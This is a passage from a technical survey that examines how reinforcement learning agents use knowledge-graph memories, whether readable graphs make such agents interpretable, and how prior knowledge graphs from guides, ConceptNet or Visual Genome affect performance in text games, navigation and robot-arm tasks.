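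The answering head's choice of rule probably matters little in this house. If memory holds only one location for an object, all three rules return it. The choice matters only for a moving object that the agent has seen in at least two rooms, and the memory described earlier held few moving objects even at the end of the episode. This may be one reason the learned choice scored only slightly higher than the best fixed combinations. It may also explain why the R-GCN version did almost as well as the StarE version. The network doesn't need to compare the timestamps of Sarah's two locations, because the rule it selects does that.

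Kim and colleagues also tried a single head with 27 options, one for every combination of rules, but it did worse than three heads with three options each. They suggest that with three heads, each option gets more feedback from the same rewards.

### Keeping or dropping each new fact

A network can also control what enters the memory. In the memory-transfer paper, Kim and colleagues fix the rules for answering, exploring and deleting, and train a network to select which newly observed facts go into long-term memory. The same small network estimates two values for each fact separately, one for keeping it and one for dropping it. Six facts can be kept or dropped in $2^6 = 64$ combinations, and a network with a fixed list of combinations wouldn't fit because the number of facts changes from room to room.

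The training target has to cope with the changing number of facts. Suppose the agent observes six facts at one step and five at the next. The procedure puts both sets in random order, pairs the first five facts of each, and leaves the sixth fact of the earlier step without an update. For pair $j$ the target is

$$y_j = r + \gamma \max_{a \in \{\text{keep},\, \text{drop}\}} Q(M', j, a)$$

where $M'$ is the next memory state and $j$ picks out the fact that happened to land in that position. If (sarah, at_location, kitchen) is paired with (hallway, north, wall), the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the better of the wall fact's two values is 4, then the target for the decision about Sarah is $1 + 0.95 \times 4 = 4.8$. The other four pairs use the same reward, whether or not their facts had anything to do with the answer.

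The random pairing makes the target noisy, though noise can average out over many updates. The version that scored best has another problem, because its network receives only the newly observed facts. Sarah's location is no longer in the input, so the estimate for the next step can't depend directly on whether the agent kept it. If the agent answers "kitchen" correctly ten steps later, the reward can't be credited directly to the decision to keep that fact. The agent still learned to keep nearly all the object locations that its test questions asked about. Perhaps the facts that help later also tend to help immediately, but Kim and colleagues don't test this. They describe the matching procedure as practical rather than theoretically complete.

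The network also leaves out the relation when it represents a triple. It joins only the vectors of the head and the tail after message passing. Suppose the kitchen has walls to the north and east. The triples (kitchen, north, wall) and (kitchen, east, wall) have the same head and tail, so they get identical vectors and values. An R-GCN would change the vectors for the kitchen and the wall, but both triples would still use the same two vectors and so get identical values.

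In this house, the missing relation may not matter much. A link between a person and a room has to be at_location, and a link between two rooms has to be a compass direction, so a model can infer nearly everything about a relation from its nodes except which direction it is. That would explain how the plain GCN could do well, but not why it scored far higher than the R-GCN and StarE, which also had access to the nodes. Those two models have extra weights, which may have been hard to train in 200 episodes.

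### A network for the type of action, rules for the rest

The networks in the two previous designs manage the memory or the rules that use it. In *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the network helps choose the action itself. The agent plays computer-generated cooking games, in which it has to collect ingredients and prepare them according to a recipe. It doesn't build its own graph, because the game supplies a correct one at every step. A graph encoder first picks a type of action, such as "take", "cut" or "cook", and rules then choose a particular action of that type.

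Both parts learn from examples. Mu and colleagues first trained an ordinary neural agent by Q-learning, let it play the training games with some random actions mixed in, and collected 300,000 of its decisions. The graph encoder learned to predict the type of action that this teacher had chosen. A counting procedure found the rules. It replaces specific names with placeholders, so that (potato, in, player) becomes (object, in, player), and scores each edge $e$ for each action type $k$:

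$$I_k(e) = \text{freq}_k(e) \cdot \log \frac{1}{\text{freq}(e)}$$

Here $\text{freq}_k(e)$ is the share of states with an action of type $k$ that contain the edge, and $\text{freq}(e)$ is the share of all states that contain it. For example, an edge found in 90% of the "cut" states but only 20% of all states scores $0.9 \times \ln 5$, or about 1.45. An edge found in every state scores zero, because it can't help distinguish between types of action. The procedure keeps every edge that scores above a threshold.

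For "cut" actions in the easiest games, it found four edges: the player is holding the object, the object needs the kind of cutting that the action performs, the object is part of the recipe, and the object is uncut. To choose an action, the agent counts how many of the four are in the current graph. If the player is holding an uncut potato that must be sliced for the recipe, "slice potato" gets four points, while "dice potato" and "chop potato" get three each.

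Only the edge (potato, needs, sliced) separates the right action from the wrong ones. Without it, all three would tie. The rules also can't correct the network. If the network picks "take" when the agent should cut, the rules will still find the best object to take. The rules come from the teacher's choices, so they depend on a competent teacher. The method failed when Mu and colleagues used a random teacher.

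### The whole graph as one vector

KG-A2C, the agent of Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht that tests its guesses about objects with "examine", leaves the least to rules. At each step it combines three sources of information into one state vector:

$$s_t = g_t \oplus o_t \oplus c_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins vectors end to end. The vector $g_t$ encodes the graph, $o_t$ encodes the text, and $c_t$ is the game score written in binary. The text consists of the room description, the game's latest reply, the inventory and the agent's previous command, each of which passes through its own recurrent network.

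The agent computes $g_t$ with a *graph attention network*, a form of message passing that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Relations enter through each node's starting vector rather than through a separate matrix for each relation. This vector is the average of the embeddings for the node's name and for the relations on its incoming edges, so (key, in, chest) and (key, on, chest) give the chest different starting vectors. But averaging does not preserve which relation belongs to which object. If the key is in the chest and a lamp is on it, the chest's starting vector averages "chest", "in" and "on". Swapping the key and the lamp changes neither this average nor the resulting graph vector.

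A decoder builds a command from $s_t$. It first chooses a template such as "put __ on __", then fills each blank with a word that depends on the template and any words already chosen. Training uses the *actor-critic* method, in which one part of the network, the critic, estimates the value of the current state. A command becomes more likely when it leads to a better result than the critic's estimate.

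Zork1 has 237 templates with up to two blanks and a vocabulary of 697 words, which allows about 115 million commands. A *mask* reduces this number by limiting the decoder to words for things in the graph. If the graph contains 30 usable words, at most $237 \times 30^2 = 213{,}300$ commands remain. The mask also admits some other words at random, because a game occasionally requires the agent to name something it has not yet met.

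The mask is the one place where the triples affect the command without first becoming part of a vector, and mistakes in the graph can make it block words the agent needs. Q*BERT's graph of the kitchen in Zork1 lacked the bottle on the table. An agent with that graph and this mask couldn't take the bottle unless the mask let in the right word by chance. In Deephome, the game where Q*BERT's question answering was least accurate, KG-A2C averaged 1 point with the mask and 29.2 without it. Poor extraction is only a possible explanation, because the two agents extract facts differently. The mask helped KG-A2C in more games than it hurt.

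KG-A2C also needs more than the mask to learn. During training, the software running the game provides a list of commands that would change something in the game, which the agent uses as extra guidance. Without that guidance, it scored nothing in Zork1.

Most learned designs, then, convert the graph into embeddings before choosing an action. The clearest exception is the second half of the hybrid policy, where rules choose a particular action directly from the triples, but only after a network has used embeddings to choose the type of action. KG-A2C relies on vectors even more, because it uses them as memory alongside the graph. Its text networks start each step from the hidden vectors of the previous step, so its commands can depend on information that no triple records.

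## Does a readable graph make the agent interpretable?

A person could read every triple in KG-A2C's memory and still not know why the agent typed a particular command. Whether a readable graph makes an agent interpretable therefore depends on what "interpretable" means. People use the word for at least five properties, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
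|---|---|---|
| Readability | A person can tell what the memory contains | The reader finds Sarah in the kitchen |
| Traceability | A person can follow each change to the memory, and each answer, to particular facts and rules | "Kitchen" came from the fact added at step 10 and the most-recently-added rule |
| Faithfulness | The facts cited as the reason for an action are the ones that caused it | Without the fact from step 10, the agent would have answered differently |
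| Correctability | Editing a fact changes the agent's behaviour to match | Someone replaces "kitchen" with "study", and the agent answers "study" |
| Predictability | A person who reads the memory can tell what the agent will do | The reader says "kitchen" before the agent does |

Storing facts as triples gives an agent readability almost automatically, but the other four properties also depend on the policy. Alansary and Ehab (2024), in *Towards Knowledge-Augmented Agents for Efficient and Interpretable Learning in Sequential Decision Problems*, argue without experiments that agents with an explicit knowledge base can remain "fully or partially interpretable". Their proposed graph stores rules for acting. In their four-by-four grid example, one rule is to go right in row c, and a more specific one is to go down on reaching the last column. A reader of these rules can predict the agent's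 next move. A state graph contains facts about the world instead, and a reader can't tell from (sarah, at_location, kitchen) where the agent will go.

To get from a readable state graph to an interpretable agent, an argument needs four premises:

1. A person can read the facts in the memory.
2. The facts mean the same to the agent as they do to the person.
3. The policy depends on these facts and on little else.
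4. A person can follow how the policy depends on them.

RoomKG's purely symbolic agents satisfy all four premises about as well as any agent could, because their answers and moves follow from the stored triples and fixed rules. The premises become doubtful once a network learns part of the policy or the memory gets large.

### Can a person read the facts?

One triple is easy to read, but a RoomKG memory can hold 512 entries, each with three annotations. At five seconds an entry, reading them all would take about 43 minutes. Kim and colleagues' published drawings of the memory are of limited help because they leave out the annotations. A reader who found Sarah in two rooms couldn't tell from them which one the agent would name.

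A person can check some decisions without reading the whole memory. If the question is about Sarah, a search returns two facts, and no others matter when a fixed rule produces the answer. Checking a move takes more work because the move depends on the map between the agent and the nearest unvisited room, which may involve dozens of triples. If a network combines vectors from the entire memory, a person doesn't know in advance which part to read.

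A chain of facts can also be hard to understand even when each fact is short. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer questions using ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge. They sampled 30 questions that one model, MHGRN, had answered correctly, and for each answer choice they found the path through the graph that the model weighted most heavily. On a scale from 0 to 1, three people's ratings of these paths averaged about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for relevance to the question and answer.

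These numbers are rough because the raters agreed only slightly and also saw paths for wrong answer choices, which may explain some of the low relevance. RoomKG has only five relations, all with obvious meanings, so its triples would probably get better ratings. Still, the result suggests that triples aren't always readable.

### Do the facts mean the same to the agent?

A relation name means something to an agent only if it affects what the agent does. In the best version of the keep-or-drop model, published in May 2026, the names don't affect the learned decisions. That version uses a GCN, which Kim and colleagues describe in their meta-policy paper as ignoring relations and annotations. If someone replaced every "at_location" in the network's input with "hates", the model would keep and drop the same facts. Kim and colleagues also write that relations and annotations enter the decision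 indirectly, through message passing. That can be true of the versions with an R-GCN or StarE encoder, but not of the best one.

The rest of the agent would stop working, because its query for Sarah looks for at_location. So at_location has its ordinary meaning in the fixed rules but no meaning in the network. This rarely misleads a reader in this house, but it could in a text game, where the same two things can be related in several ways.

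Raman and colleagues tested more directly whether trained models use a graph as people would. They trained each model on the original graph, froze its weights, and altered every edge. The table gives MHGRN's percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions. It also gives scores for RippleNet, a film recommender, on a ranking measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Graph at test time | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA | RippleNet, MovieLens-20M |
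|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 | 97.5 |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.4 | 67.3 | 97.5 |
| Each relation replaced by an implausible one | 52.2 | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| Each edge redirected to another node | 52.2 | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 | 90.2 |
| New relations chosen by reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 67.7 | 97.3 |
| No graph | 53.4 | 62.0 | 91.3 |

For the second-to-last row, Raman and colleagues trained a program to choose relations that would make the graph implausible while keeping the model's score high. They measured the change to the OpenBookQA graph with a separate model that estimates how plausible a triple is. The average plausibility fell from 0.93 to 0.25, but MHGRN's score fell by only 0.3 points.

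The OpenBookQA column gives the strongest evidence against explanations that cite triples. MHGRN did almost as well with ten edges as with the whole graph. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph's entire contribution with a vector of zeros, MHGRN scored 66.4%, which is 4.4 points above the model with no graph. The original graph's advantage was 6 points. So nearly three-quarters of that advantage required no facts from the graph at test time, and an explanation that credited the advantage to particular triples would be mostly wrong. The rest of the model may have learned something useful while training with the graph.

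On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple alterations eliminated the graph's advantage, so MHGRN did depend on the graph there. A reinforcement learning program that searched for relation changes that would do little harm preserved 2.1 of the 3.8 points. This shows that a model can use a graph that makes little sense to people, but it doesn't show that the model ignores relations altogether. RippleNet depended on which items the graph linked, but hardly at all on the names of the links.

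None of these models is a reinforcement learning agent, and they all have information besides the graph, such as the wording of the question. An agent in RoomKG may have no source for Sarah's location except its memory, in which case it can't ignore the graph and still answer well. Freezing the models also limits the conclusion to how they used the graph after training. Shuffling the graph before training would test whether a model needed the correct facts to learn.

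### Does the policy depend on the facts and little else?

A policy that also receives the game's text can bypass its graph. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, built HEX-RL, an agent with such a policy, to explain each command by the facts behind it. HEX-RL builds its graph by answering questions, as Q\*BERT does, and divides it into four parts: the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other facts such as locations. An attention network weights the nodes in each part. To explain a command, the agent takes the triples attached to the highest-weighted nodes and turns them into sentences such as "I have bottle".

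Leaving out some intermediate steps, the vector from which HEX-RL chooses its command is

$$v_t = g_t + \sum_i \alpha_i \odot o_{t,i} + \sum_j \beta_j \odot g'_{t,j}$$

Here $g_t$ encodes the whole graph, the vectors $o_{t,i}$ encode the text, and the vectors $g'_{t,j}$ encode the four parts of the graph. The attention weights are $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The explanation uses only the $\beta$ weights. These compare nodes with each other, so a high weight means a node counted for more than other nodes, not that the graph counted for more than the text.

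An agent can make fair progress from the text alone. Across nine games, an agent with no graph averaged 22.6% completion, against 27.2% for HEX-RL with the same kind of reward. This shows that the bypass could be useful to HEX-RL, though it doesn't prove that HEX-RL relies on the text. The graph does affect commands directly in one way. A mask like KG-A2C's normally lets HEX-RL name only things in its graph.

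Peng and colleagues tested the explanations on 40 people recruited online, most of them unfamiliar with the games. Each participant compared ten pairs of explanations from a pool of 60, drawn from Zork1, Library and Balances. One explanation in each pair came from HEX-RL's graph, and the other was a phrase that an attention network had picked from the game text. Participants chose which one made them more confident that the agent had made the right choice, which seemed more human, and which helped them understand the choice. At least five people judged each pair, and Peng and colleagues counted the majority preference. Participants preferred the graph explanations on all three questions, with statistically significant differences (p < 0.05).

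This is good evidence that people prefer sentences made from triples to phrases cut from a room description, but much weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because participants couldn't check whether the cited facts caused the command. Participants also saw the command before they judged the explanations, so the study didn't measure whether the facts would have helped them predict it. The answers to the three questions were strongly correlated (coefficients of 0.67 to 0.89), so they may largely reflect one general impression of which explanation was better.

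HEX-RL's published examples show that a readable explanation can still be uninformative or wrong. HEX-RL explains "take egg" with "egg is interactable", which is true but would justify "open egg" just as well. It explains "open bottle" partly with "I have bottle", although the game's description puts the bottle on the kitchen table. Peng and colleagues count both as cases where the graph did better than the text. They acknowledge that errors in the graph lead to bad explanations, and that the method fails when the real reason isn't a type of fact the graph records.

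HEX-RL can also explain a command by its later use. It records 300 games after training, looks for steps that tend to occur together, and filters the candidates with a language model and some fixed rules. It can then explain "take egg" by the later command "open egg". Participants found that these explanations made the agent's actions easier to understand in light of its goal. But the explanations describe what the game requires, and a policy that took every object it found could get the same explanation.

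A designer can prevent the policy from using information outside the graph by giving it only triples as input. The RoomKG agents with graph memories work this way, so the premise that the policy depends on little else is true of them by design. It is still difficult to work out how their networks use the triples.

### Can a person follow the dependence?

The most detailed record of such a network comes from the keep-or-drop paper. Kim and colleagues logged every decision of one trained model, the best version, over 100 steps of testing:

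| Type of fact | Observed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own location | 100 | 98 |
| Location of an object that appears in the test questions | 60 | 58 |
| Link from a room to a neighbouring room or wall | 400 | 68 |
| Total | 560 | 224 |

The log makes the memory partly traceable, because anyone can check whether the network dropped a missing fact. The logged decisions also mostly follow a rule simple enough to help with prediction. The rule "keep locations, drop map links" matches 488 of the 560 decisions (87%), while predicting "drop" every time would match 60%. The 87% is probably a little high, since the rule comes from the same log it is tested on. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the log to predict new decisions.

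The reasons for the pattern are less clear. The network may keep an object's location because questions will ask about it, or it may keep the location of any object. The log can't be used to tell which, because the three types of fact add up to the full 560 decisions, so every object location in the log belongs to an object from the test questions.

In the best version, the network receives only the newly observed facts. It has no information about what is already in memory, so duplication can't explain why it drops a map link. Kim and colleagues suggest that map links are less valuable because the walls keep changing. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the network kept all the links around the playroom at step 8 and dropped all four around the studio at step 26. The log records these decisions but not the reasons for them.

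The meta-policy's choices are also only partly interpretable. In a recorded test episode, the answering head first favoured the most-recently-used rule and later the most-recently-added one. Kim and colleagues suggest that early on, facts the agent has just used are likely to still be relevant, whereas later the newest observations are more often decisive. A person can see which rule the agent chose and check its result by hand, but the readable memory doesn't show why the head's estimates changed, because those depend on learned weights.

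### Changing one fact

An intervention can test several of the premises at once. Someone changes one stored fact, a reader predicts from the edited memory what the agent will do, and the agent then acts with everything else held constant. If $M_i$ is the memory after edit $i$, $x_i$ the agent's other input, $\pi$ the policy and $\hat a_i$ the reader's prediction, the score over $n$ edits is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_i = \pi(M_i, x_i)\big]$$

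The bracket equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Some edits should change the action and others should not, because otherwise a reader could do well by always predicting a change or never predicting one. The reader should also be someone other than the agent's designer, at least if the aim is to learn whether the memory is useful to ordinary users.

In the Sarah example, one stored fact places her in the living room and another, added at step 10, places her in the kitchen. With a fixed answer rule, a reader can work out the effect of any edit:

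| Edit | Most recently added | Most recently used | Most frequently used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | kitchen | living | living |
| Change "kitchen" to "study" | study | living | living |
| Change "living" to "study" | kitchen | study | study |
| Raise the living-room fact's *time_added* to 11 | living | living | living |
| Delete the living-room fact | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |

None of these edits changes the agent's next move, because Sarah's location isn't part of the map the search uses. A reader who knows the rules should therefore get a perfect score. A reader can also correct the agent. If the most-frequently-used rule keeps returning the living room, deleting that fact stops the error from reinforcing itself.

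Suppose the meta-policy chooses the rule and currently selects the one that returns the most recently added fact. After someone changes "kitchen" to "study", that rule would return "study", and the other two would return "living". But the edit also changes the input to the graph encoder, so the meta-policy might switch to another rule. A reader can tell that the answer will be one of these two rooms, but can't be certain which without running the network. The result of deleting the living-room fact is easier to predict, because all three rules would then agree.

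The choice of encoder also matters, because one that uses more of the readable memory can make the agent harder to predict. Suppose someone raises the kitchen fact's *num_recalled* from 1 to 9. A GCN or an R-GCN doesn't use that number, so the head keeps its current rule and the answer stays "kitchen". With StarE, the new number can affect the head's estimates, and if the head switches to the most-recently-used rule, the answer becomes "living".

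A policy like HEX-RL's would be harder still to interpret. It might, for example, play in this house and receive a written description of each room. If someone then changed the stored fact to put Sarah in the study, the hidden vector from the text might still encode the earlier sighting in the kitchen. If the agent kept answering "kitchen", the stored fact would not have caused its answer, however much attention that fact received. A simple check on faithfulness for the real HEX-RL would be to delete the triple that an explanation cites and see whether the command changes more often than when a random triple is deleted. Peng and colleagues relied on people's ratings instead.

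### The same test on a vector memory

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this test on an agent with no graph. The agent is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Each of the network's three recurrent layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

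Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers might represent the agent's plans. They checked with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Another predicted whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe computes a score for each of five classes, the four directions and "never":

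$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the vector of 32 numbers for the square, and $w_k$ is a learned vector for class $k$. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. As a control, they trained similar probes on the raw picture of the board, and these did far worse. A probe on the network's activations has only 160 weights, so it's unlikely to be computing the plan by itself.

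A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Lambrechts's statistical comparison, which found information about belief states in recurrent networks, has the same limitation. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations, replacing $g$ with $g + w_k$. This raises the probe's score for class $k$ by $w_k \cdot w_k$, which is always positive.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the probes had found the agent's real plan, this should make the agent take the long route. It did so and solved the level in 98.8% of cases when they changed the third layer, and in at least 90% when they changed either of the others.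 Random vectors of similar size succeeded in roughly 30% of cases. Changing a box's planned route succeeded less often, in 56% to 81% of cases depending on the layer, but still more often than using random vectors.

So there is direct evidence of faithfulness and some correctability for this vector-based agent, which neither the HEX-RL ratings nor the keep-or-drop log provides for a graph-based one. An opaque memory can still become readable. But Sokoban shows the agent the whole board, so the probes found plans rather than memories of things out of sight. The network's layers also have the same layout as the board, which helped the probes. Finding Sarah in the hidden vector of a RoomKG agent could be much harder, and the vector may not contain her location at all.

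Editing a triple also takes much less work. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts to look for, collect thousands of episodes, train separate probes for each layer, and repeat part of the intervention at every step. An edited triple stays in the graph until the agent updates or deletes it, and anyone who knows the relation names can make the edit.

Later work on the same kind of Sokoban agent relies less on probes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes individual channels that directly represent the agent's tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later on. Each channel holds one number per square. The paper also examines the learned weights that extend a plan from one square to the next. It explains how the network computes its plan, which the keep-or-drop log does not show, but it covers only one type of network playing one puzzle game.

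## Knowledge graphs given to agents as prior knowledge

Every fact about Sarah in the earlier examples came from the agent's own observations. A designer can also supply facts that the agent has never observed, for instance that apples belong in refrigerators or that a key opens a door. A graph of such facts is a *prior graph*. The facts may come from experts, texts or databases, and the agent may receive the graph before or during training.

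A prior graph usually describes what is typical, while a *state graph*, the kind in the previous sections, describes one world at one time. In a game about tidying a kitchen, (apple, on, table) would be in the state graph and (apple, at_location, refrigerator) in the prior graph. The agent needs both facts to know where the apple is and where it belongs. But RoomKG uses at_location for where something is now, so a program that merges the two graphs should mark which facts are prior.

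Whether a graph counts as prior knowledge depends on where its facts come from, whatever the task. In *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot updates a graph of nearby objects from its current observation at every step, and a graph encoder compresses it into 32 numbers. This is a state graph. The robot-arm system described below sounds similar, but its facts come from a graph built beforehand.

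Some research on "reinforcement learning with knowledge graphs" concerns a different problem, in which the graph is the environment. DeepPath (Xiong, Hoang and Wang, 2017) and MINERVA (Das and colleagues, 2017) train agents to walk through a large database of facts. To find the country where Sarah's employer is based, such an agent might start at the node "Sarah", follow a "works_for" edge to a company, and then follow a "located_in" edge to a country. Its position is a node, its actions are the edges leading out of that node, and in MINERVA it earns a reward for stopping at the right answer. People can read the path afterwards, but MINERVA's own record of the walk is the hidden vector of an LSTM, so success at this task is not evidence that graphs work as memories.

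### Advice from game guides

Ammanabrolu and Riedl's text-game agent uses its graph to rank possible commands, preferring those whose objects and relations appear in the graph. The ranking is of little use at the start of a new game because the graph is empty. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Knowledge Graphs* (2019), Ammanabrolu and Riedl therefore filled the graph in advance. They ran OpenIE and some of their extraction rules on online guides to text adventures, including guides to a genre or a particular game when available. These guides can't supply a map of the rooms, but they describe common actions and what a player can do with common objects.

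These seed facts affect the policy in two ways. The triples themselves influence how commands are ranked, and the graph encoder also incorporates them into the vector that the network uses to estimate each command's value.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl combined seeding with two other kinds of transfer. They pre-trained parts of the network to answer questions about one game, and trained the whole network on a second game before copying its weights to the target game. The second method transfers no triples, because each game has its own map. The table gives results for 9:05, a short game with an everyday setting. All four agents received extra reward during training for actions that matched a perfect walkthrough.

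| Agent | Average reward after training | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 16.5 | 1,267 |
| Question-answering pre-training | 17.4 | 1,127 |
| Seed graph | 16.7 | 1,393 |
| Seed graph, pre-training and copied weights | 19.7 | 275 |

The paper's conclusion that the agent performs "up to 80% better" refers to the last column. The full system needed 275 steps, about 78% fewer than the 1267 needed by the agent without transfer, while a perfect player needs 25. The full system's reward was only 19% higher. The seed graph alone made the agent about 10% slower. Ammanabrolu and Riedl report no agent that had the copied weights but no seed graph, so it's impossible to tell how much the graph contributed to the 78% reduction.

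Seeding helped more in the horror games. In Afflicted, it cut the number of steps from 1,935 to 1,125. In the first chapter of Anchorhead, the agent without transfer got stuck at a reward of about 7, where the player has to look up the name "Verlac" in a file cabinet without having seen it before. The seeded agent finished the chapter, with an average reward of 26.6. If one of the guides mentioned Verlac, the graph contained part of the solution, and the improvement is much less interesting than one that came from general knowledge about horror stories. Question-answering pre-training also got the agent past the file cabinet, with an average reward of 24.8.

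The baseline agent also builds a state graph, so these comparisons test the value of extra facts and don't show whether graphs work better than vector memories. Ammanabrolu and Riedl conclude that the graph gives a more "interpretable" mapping between games, but they measured only rewards and steps.

### Everyday knowledge in text games

ConceptNet, the graph of everyday knowledge that Raman and colleagues used in their tests, covers ordinary objects in general, so it can supply facts even when there is no guide to extract them from. In *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) gave parts of this graph to an agent that had to tidy a kitchen. Ten objects had a proper place, five others were distractions, and each correctly placed object earned a point.

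The agent matches words in the game's text to ConceptNet entries and retrieves the links between them. A GCN then computes a vector for each node, and the agent averages these into one vector for the whole graph:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{|V_t|} \sum_{i \in V_t} z_i$$

Here $V_t$ is the set of nodes at step $t$ and $z_i$ is the vector of node $i$. The policy combines $g_t$ with a recurrent network's summary of the text so far and with vectors for the available commands, which are computed partly from the node vectors. The knowledge therefore reaches the policy as embeddings, alongside the recurrent network's vector memory.

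Over five runs, the agent did better with ConceptNet than with the text alone, and better still when it received only the links between things it had already encountered rather than all the links at the start. Murugesan and colleagues explain that the full graph overwhelms the agent. Averaging the nodes to get $g_t$ may be part of the reason. The refrigerator accounts for a quarter of $g_t$ in a graph of 4 nodes but a twentieth in a graph of 20, so adding true but irrelevant facts gives the relevant ones less weight.

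The other task was to collect a single ingredient in one room and cook a meal with it. The best agent had the game's complete and correct state graph but no ConceptNet. This makes sense because the game places ingredients at random, so knowing where carrots usually are doesn't help an agent find one.

One weakness of the kitchen task as a test is that its designers knew ConceptNet contained the facts it required. *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) corrects this by taking 190 household objects and their proper places from websites for people learning English. Ten annotators judged the game's choice of place reasonable in 669 of 700 ratings. They also accepted 47 of 300 alternatives that the game counts as wrong, so an agent with good common sense would lose some points.

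Murugesan and colleagues' agent can retrieve knowledge from ConceptNet in three ways. The simplest fetches every link between things the agent has met. A stricter one keeps only links between objects and possible containers, such as the one from apple to refrigerator. The broadest also adds neighbouring concepts that haven't appeared in the game, such as "fruit". A graph attention network encodes the result, and another attention layer relates it to the text. The researchers report that agents with this knowledge performed better and acted more efficiently than agents without it, but still did much worse than human players. They held back a third of the objects for a separate test, so agents couldn't have learned during training where those objects go.

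### Where objects usually are

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Semantic Navigation using Scene Priors*, trained an agent to find named objects in simulated rooms from camera images. They gave it a knowledge graph built from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 pictures in which people have labelled objects and their relations. The graph links two kinds of object if some relation between them occurs more than three times in the collection.

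The graph given to the network records only whether an edge exists. It omits the type of relation, as the GCN did with the key and the chest, and doesn't distinguish a relation found in four pictures from one found in thousands. Each node starts with a vector for the object's name and an image classifier's scores for the current view. After three rounds of message passing, the encoder produces one number per node. The policy receives these numbers along with the image and the name of the target.

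Training rewards the agent only for finding the target, so the single number for each object need not have a readable meaning. A high value for "fridge", for example, may not mean that the agent should look there. Yang and colleagues list no contributions concerning interpretability.

The baseline was the same actor-critic agent without the graph. The table shows the percentage of searches that succeeded if the agent had to decide for itself when it had arrived.

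| Test | Random moves | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rooms, new objects | 2.0 | 9.9 | 17.1 |
| New rooms, familiar objects | 3.9 | 10.4 | 13.4 |
| New rooms, new objects | 2.6 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

The graph helped in every case, although even the better agent failed more than four times out of five. The largest gain in the table, in percentage points, was for familiar objects in familiar kitchens, where the success rate rose from 51.0% to 72.7%. This is a little odd, because general knowledge should matter least where the agent has trained on the same rooms and objects. The relative gain was larger for new objects in familiar rooms, which better fits the idea that the graph supplies useful prior knowledge. However, the graph branch also gives the policy classifier scores and additional weights, which may have helped regardless of which objects the graph linked. Yang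 and colleagues say that further ablation tests show that the graph is useful.

This line of work continues. *Graph-MambaNav* (2026) applies knowledge of relations between objects to the same general task with a newer type of network.

### Scene facts as word vectors

*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Knowledge for Robotic Manipulators* (Güitta-López, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior graph for a task that seems to need less knowledge. A simulated robot arm has to bring its gripper to a mug, a bottle or a cereal box, guided by a small camera image. The graph contains facts such as (mug, hasColor, red) and (bottle, hasShape, cylindrical). A program selects the facts about the scene, writes their labels as one sentence, and converts that sentence into numbers with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from a large body of text, so the policy never receives the triples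 directly.

The researchers tested two robots, TIAGo and IRB120. In half the experiments each object had a fixed colour, and in the other half it had one of two colours. The table shows how often the gripper reached its target, as a percentage, with the size of the policy's LSTM in brackets.

| Robot and colours | No graph | Object types | Types and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIAGo, fixed | 60 (128) | 70 (278) | 72 (278) |
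| IRB120, fixed | 80 (128) | 91 (278) | 92 (278) |
| TIAGo, varying | 63 (128) | 62 (278) | 79 (428) |
| IRB120, varying | 76 (128) | 87 (278) | 86 (428) |

When colours varied, the agents with the full description also reached their best performance after 24 million training steps, compared with 56 or 57 million for the baselines. The paper's claim of up to 60% less learning time comes from this difference. With fixed colours, the IRB120 needed 60 million steps with or without the full description.

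It is hard to see why the facts would produce these gains. Güitta-López and colleagues write that the embedding does not change during training. If that is literally true, it can't indicate whether the robot is facing a mug or a bottle. Suppose a layer of the network receives visual features $x_t$ and a constant embedding $c$. It computes

$$W_x x_t + W_c c + b = W_x x_t + b'$$

where $b' = W_c c + b$. The embedding only changes the constant offset, which the network could have learned anyway.

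The larger LSTM is one alternative explanation. If the sizes in the table apply to both its input and its hidden vector, the 278-unit version has nearly five times as many weights as the baseline, and the 428-unit version about eleven times. But size can't be the full explanation, since TIAGo gained nothing from the 278-unit network when the colours varied. The paper doesn't report a baseline with a larger LSTM and no facts, which would help to test this explanation.

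The statistical tests don't settle it either, because they compare 30 evaluation runs with different random seeds for each model, apparently using one trained network per condition. These runs can show that one trained network is better than another, but not that the difference would reappear if the researchers retrained both.

### The structure of a task

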